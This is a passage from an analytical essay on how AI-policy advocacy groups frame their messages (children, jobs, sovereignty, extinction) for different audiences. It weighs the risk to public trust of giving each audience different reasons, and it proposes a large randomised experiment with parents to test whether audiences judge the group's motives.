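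The candidate doesn't seem to have lost his original supporters. In an early account of the same two experiments, Stanford News (2019) reported no significant backlash among liberals when he appealed to conservative values.

Advocacy groups need supporters to share their messages as well as agree with them, and getting them to share may be harder. *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments by Gamez-Djokic and colleagues in which people read messages they were likely to agree with. Two of the experiments, with 378 and 392 participants, used a message about abortion from a fictional local organisation. Liberals were less willing to share a message supporting abortion rights when it appealed to the sanctity of the family and social order than when it appealed to rights and autonomy. Conservatives were about equally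 willing to share an anti-abortion message with either framing.

Liberals reacted similarly to a message against separating immigrant families. They seem to have worried about spreading conservative values, which doesn't necessarily mean they had changed their minds about the cause. But most of the evidence is about hypothetical sharing, and abortion and immigration divide Americans by party much more than AI does. A supporter who joined an AI group because they worried about extinction might happily forward a leaflet about chatbots and children, but hesitate if it praised the traditional family.

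### Which frames get in each other's way

The table compares the four frames. The entries are judgements based on the campaigns and message tests described earlier, and nobody has tested every pair.

| Frame | Who has a stake | Whom it may repel | When it contradicts another frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Parents, and most people who know a child | Adults who don't want age checks or limits on what they can use | With sovereignty, if domestic chatbots escape the rules |
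| Jobs | Most workers and their families | Employers, investors and workers who expect AI to raise their pay | With sovereignty, if the country automates faster to stay ahead |
| Sovereignty | People who care most about national independence or power | People who prefer international rules, or distrust their own government more than foreign firms | With extinction, if national strength means building powerful systems sooner |
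| Extinction | Everyone, though few people feel it concerns them now | People who think it is science fiction, or who want attention on present harms | With jobs, if the group accepts rapid automation in return for retraining money |

Appeals about children and jobs are the easiest to combine because both have a wide audience and they don't conflict. Appeals about children and extinction don't conflict either, as long as the group wants the same law for both reasons. Appeals about sovereignty cause the most conflict because sovereignty can mean limiting foreign companies or racing foreign governments. But racing doesn't necessarily rule out cooperation, as the conservative men in Engagious's focus groups showed.

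### What to expect in five cases

Each percentage below is a rough judgement of the chance that a large, well-run experiment would find a result in the predicted direction. The size of each effect is much less certain.

In the first case, the licensing group gives parents, workers and scientists different reasons for the same published bill, and they find out. Support for the bill should hardly fall if the reasons are true and people judge a law mostly by the arguments for it. The work by Dür and by Hartmann and colleagues supports the second condition, so confidence in this prediction is about 70%. Trust in the group is more likely to fall than to rise (perhaps 60%), especially if the reason it left out turns out to be its main one. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mostly from Feiler and colleagues' findings on readers who notice that someone is trying to persuade them.

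A promise to a named group, such as unions or religious conservatives, is riskier. Hersh and Schaffner tested three of these narrow promises and found that voters outside the named group rated candidates lower for all three. Predicting the same for an advocacy group assumes that outsiders object partly to the policies a promise implies, and not only to how a politician would divide his time. There is about a 75% chance that outsiders would rate the advocacy group lower than if it had promised to help everyone, but only about a 40% chance that support for its law would fall noticeably.

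The reactions of the targeted group's members are harder to predict. Born-again Christians, for example, would have no party label to help them judge whether an AI group was an ally. Hersh and Schaffner had expected candidates to do better with groups that usually belong to their party's coalition, because the candidates' promises would be more credible. By the same logic, a union would probably be more convincing about jobs than an institute that had spent ten years warning about extinction.

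The break-even leak rate is the share of outsiders who can see a promise before it does more harm than good. It shows why it matters whether the group is worried about harm to its law or to itself. Suppose union members are 10% of the public and all of them see a leaflet in which the licensing group sides with unions. All the inputs in this table are invented.

| Outcome, out of 100 | Change among members | Change among outsiders who see it | Break-even leak rate |
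|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the law | +6 | −0.5 | None |
| Rating of the group | +10 | −5 | 22% |

For the group's rating, the calculation is (0.10 × 10) / (0.90 × 5), or about 22%. For the law it gives 133%, which is impossible, so the leaflet helps the law however far it spreads. If everyone saw it, average support for the law would rise by 0.15 points and the group's average rating would fall by 3.5. The group might accept that trade for a single vote in the legislature, but would be in a weaker position when it next needed donations or allies. These averages also count every outsider equally, while one committee chair who loses patience with the group could matter more than thousands of voters.

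A group that asks for incompatible policies should do worst of all. For example, it might tell scientists that it wants every country to slow down AI development, and tell nationalists that it wants their country to build the most powerful systems first. Anyone who reads both messages will doubt at least one of them and won't know which policy the group would fight for. There is about an 85% chance that these readers would trust the group less. No experiment described here tests an organisation that takes contradictory positions at the same time, but the studies of changed positions probably understate the penalty, because a politician who changes position can cite new information and a group that holds both positions at once can't.

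The group could avoid the contradiction by explaining how the two requests fit together. For example, it might want its country to stay ahead until rivals accept a treaty that inspectors can enforce, and then to slow down along with them. Some scientists and some nationalists would reject that plan, but both audiences would be responding to the same plan.

In the fourth case, a group that used to warn about extinction starts talking mostly about children but still asks for the same law. The group has changed its emphasis but not its position, so it should draw a smaller penalty than the reversals that Robison studied. Most of the public will never have heard the earlier message. The general public's opinion of the group would probably barely change (about 70% confidence).

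Long-standing supporters and journalists are more likely to notice the change in message, and the group would then need to explain it. It could truthfully say that children's use of chatbots has grown and parents have begun to report serious harm. Appealing to new information in this way worked well in Robison's patent experiment. If the real reason is that messages about children did better in a test, the group is in a weaker position, because an honest explanation would confirm the motive people suspect. Confidence that the group would lose some enthusiasm among existing supporters is only about 55%, because the findings on liberals and conservative language are only loosely comparable.

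The last case is a slogan such as "keep humans in control". Its success should depend on how much people care about AI. *Too Important to Ignore?* found in a Dutch experiment that vagueness did worse on important issues. It argues that people who care about an issue look for more information and stop filling the gaps with their own views. If that also applies to groups, the slogan should work with people who have thought little about AI and gradually lose its appeal as they pay more attention. Confidence in this prediction is only about 65% because the slogan may work as a shared goal, like peace or honest government, which people rarely object to even when they care about it.

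Legislators will probably lose patience with the slogan sooner, because they have to vote on a specific text. The Dutch paper also notes that politicians take public positions, so they can't be vague with some voters and clear with others. The same is true of a group that publishes its work. A voter who likes the slogan on its poster can also read the precise bill on its website, and may be surprised by it.

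### Why a true reason might still cost trust

Advocates can object that the first and fourth predictions shouldn't involve any penalty. When one law has several effects, a group that tells each audience about the effect that audience cares about is giving everyone relevant information. If the bill is public, nobody ends up supporting a different law from the one they intended. Most of the penalties in the voter studies come from speakers who changed their policy, left it vague or sided with one group over another, and someone with several true reasons for one policy does none of these things.

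That argument is logically correct, but audiences may be judging the group's motive. The two reasons in the donation experiment, that giving helps students and that it feels good, don't contradict each other, yet former students still seem to have given less when they read both.

A parent can also have a practical reason to care about motive. Legislators bargain over bills, and a group's main concern is a good guide to what it will give up. Suppose the licensing bill includes age limits for chatbots as well as safety tests for the most powerful systems. If the group cares most about extinction, it might give up the age limits to save the tests. The parent would then have helped pass a law that does little for children, even though every sentence in the original leaflet was true.

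Some evidence points against a penalty. In Robison's study, respondents' suspicion of political motives was unrelated to how they rated a candidate, and warnings about targeting barely weakened the advertisements that Carrella and colleagues tested. People may assume that everyone in politics chooses arguments strategically and still judge the arguments themselves.

The advocates are probably right about most of the public, who will see one of the group's messages briefly and not dwell on it. Motive is more likely to matter to people who deal with the group repeatedly, such as donors, allied organisations and legislators. It might also matter to parents who feel that the group used their fears for another purpose, but no experiment has measured this.

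### An experiment on reasons and motives

An experiment could separate the two explanations by holding the arguments fixed and changing only who heard them. Each parent would read a randomly assigned version of a short news report about a fictional organisation that wants companies to get a licence before training advanced AI. Most versions would quote two of the organisation's leaflets, one for parents and one for scientists.

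| Version | Leaflet for parents | Leaflet for scientists |
|---|---|---|
| A: no leaflets | The report says only that the group wants licences | The same |
| B: one reason | Children; wants licences | Children; wants licences |
| C: both reasons for everyone | Children and extinction; wants licences | Children and extinction; wants licences |
| D: separate reasons | Children; wants licences | Extinction; wants licences |
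| E: separate reasons, disclosed | As in D, plus a line saying that the group has other reasons and where to read them | As in D, with the same line |
| F: conflicting requests | Children; wants licences | Children; wants a complete ban |

Parents who read version C would be the main comparison group for those who read version D. Both groups would see the same arguments for the same law, so the unpopularity of extinction arguments couldn't explain a difference between them. The versions differ only in whether the organisation told everyone both reasons or gave each audience one.

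If people object only to logical inconsistency, D should do as well as C. If they also judge motive, D should do worse, and the disclosure line in E should recover some of the loss. Under both explanations, F should do worse than B. If it didn't, parents might have missed the difference between the leaflets, and we could learn little from comparing C and D. Version A would show whether a consistent group gains support or only avoids losing it, which was unclear in several studies of politicians that had no such baseline.

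The researchers should measure support for the licensing law separately from trust in the organisation, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and then ask parents what they think the organisation cares about most. Parents could also choose whether to sign a real petition for licensing and whether to donate part of a small bonus payment to a real charity that campaigns for it. If trust and donations fell but support for the law did not, this would mean that separating its reasons had harmed the organisation but not support for its law.

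The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* points between two versions at the usual 5% threshold, each version needs about

15.7 × *s*² / *d*²

readers, where *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings. Hersh and Schaffner's respondents had a standard deviation of 33 when they rated Williams. With that figure, a difference of five points requires about 680 parents for each version, or 4,100 altogether. A difference of three points requires about 1,900 for each, or 11,400 altogether, somewhat more than the 9,000 people whom Hartmann and colleagues surveyed.

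Parents who read about a leaflet in a news report may react less strongly than parents who received it, believed it and later discovered the other leaflet. A second study could test this by sending the leaflet first and the report a week later. Workers should also take part, with a leaflet about jobs instead of children, because an appeal to their own interests may look more calculated next to a warning about humanity.

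Legislators would need a different study, since there are too few of them to divide into six groups of several hundred. Researchers could show legislative staff versions C and D and ask whether they would recommend a meeting with the organisation. Even a few hundred staff members could reveal a large difference between the versions. The question matters because an advocacy group needs a meeting before it can argue for any clause of its bill.
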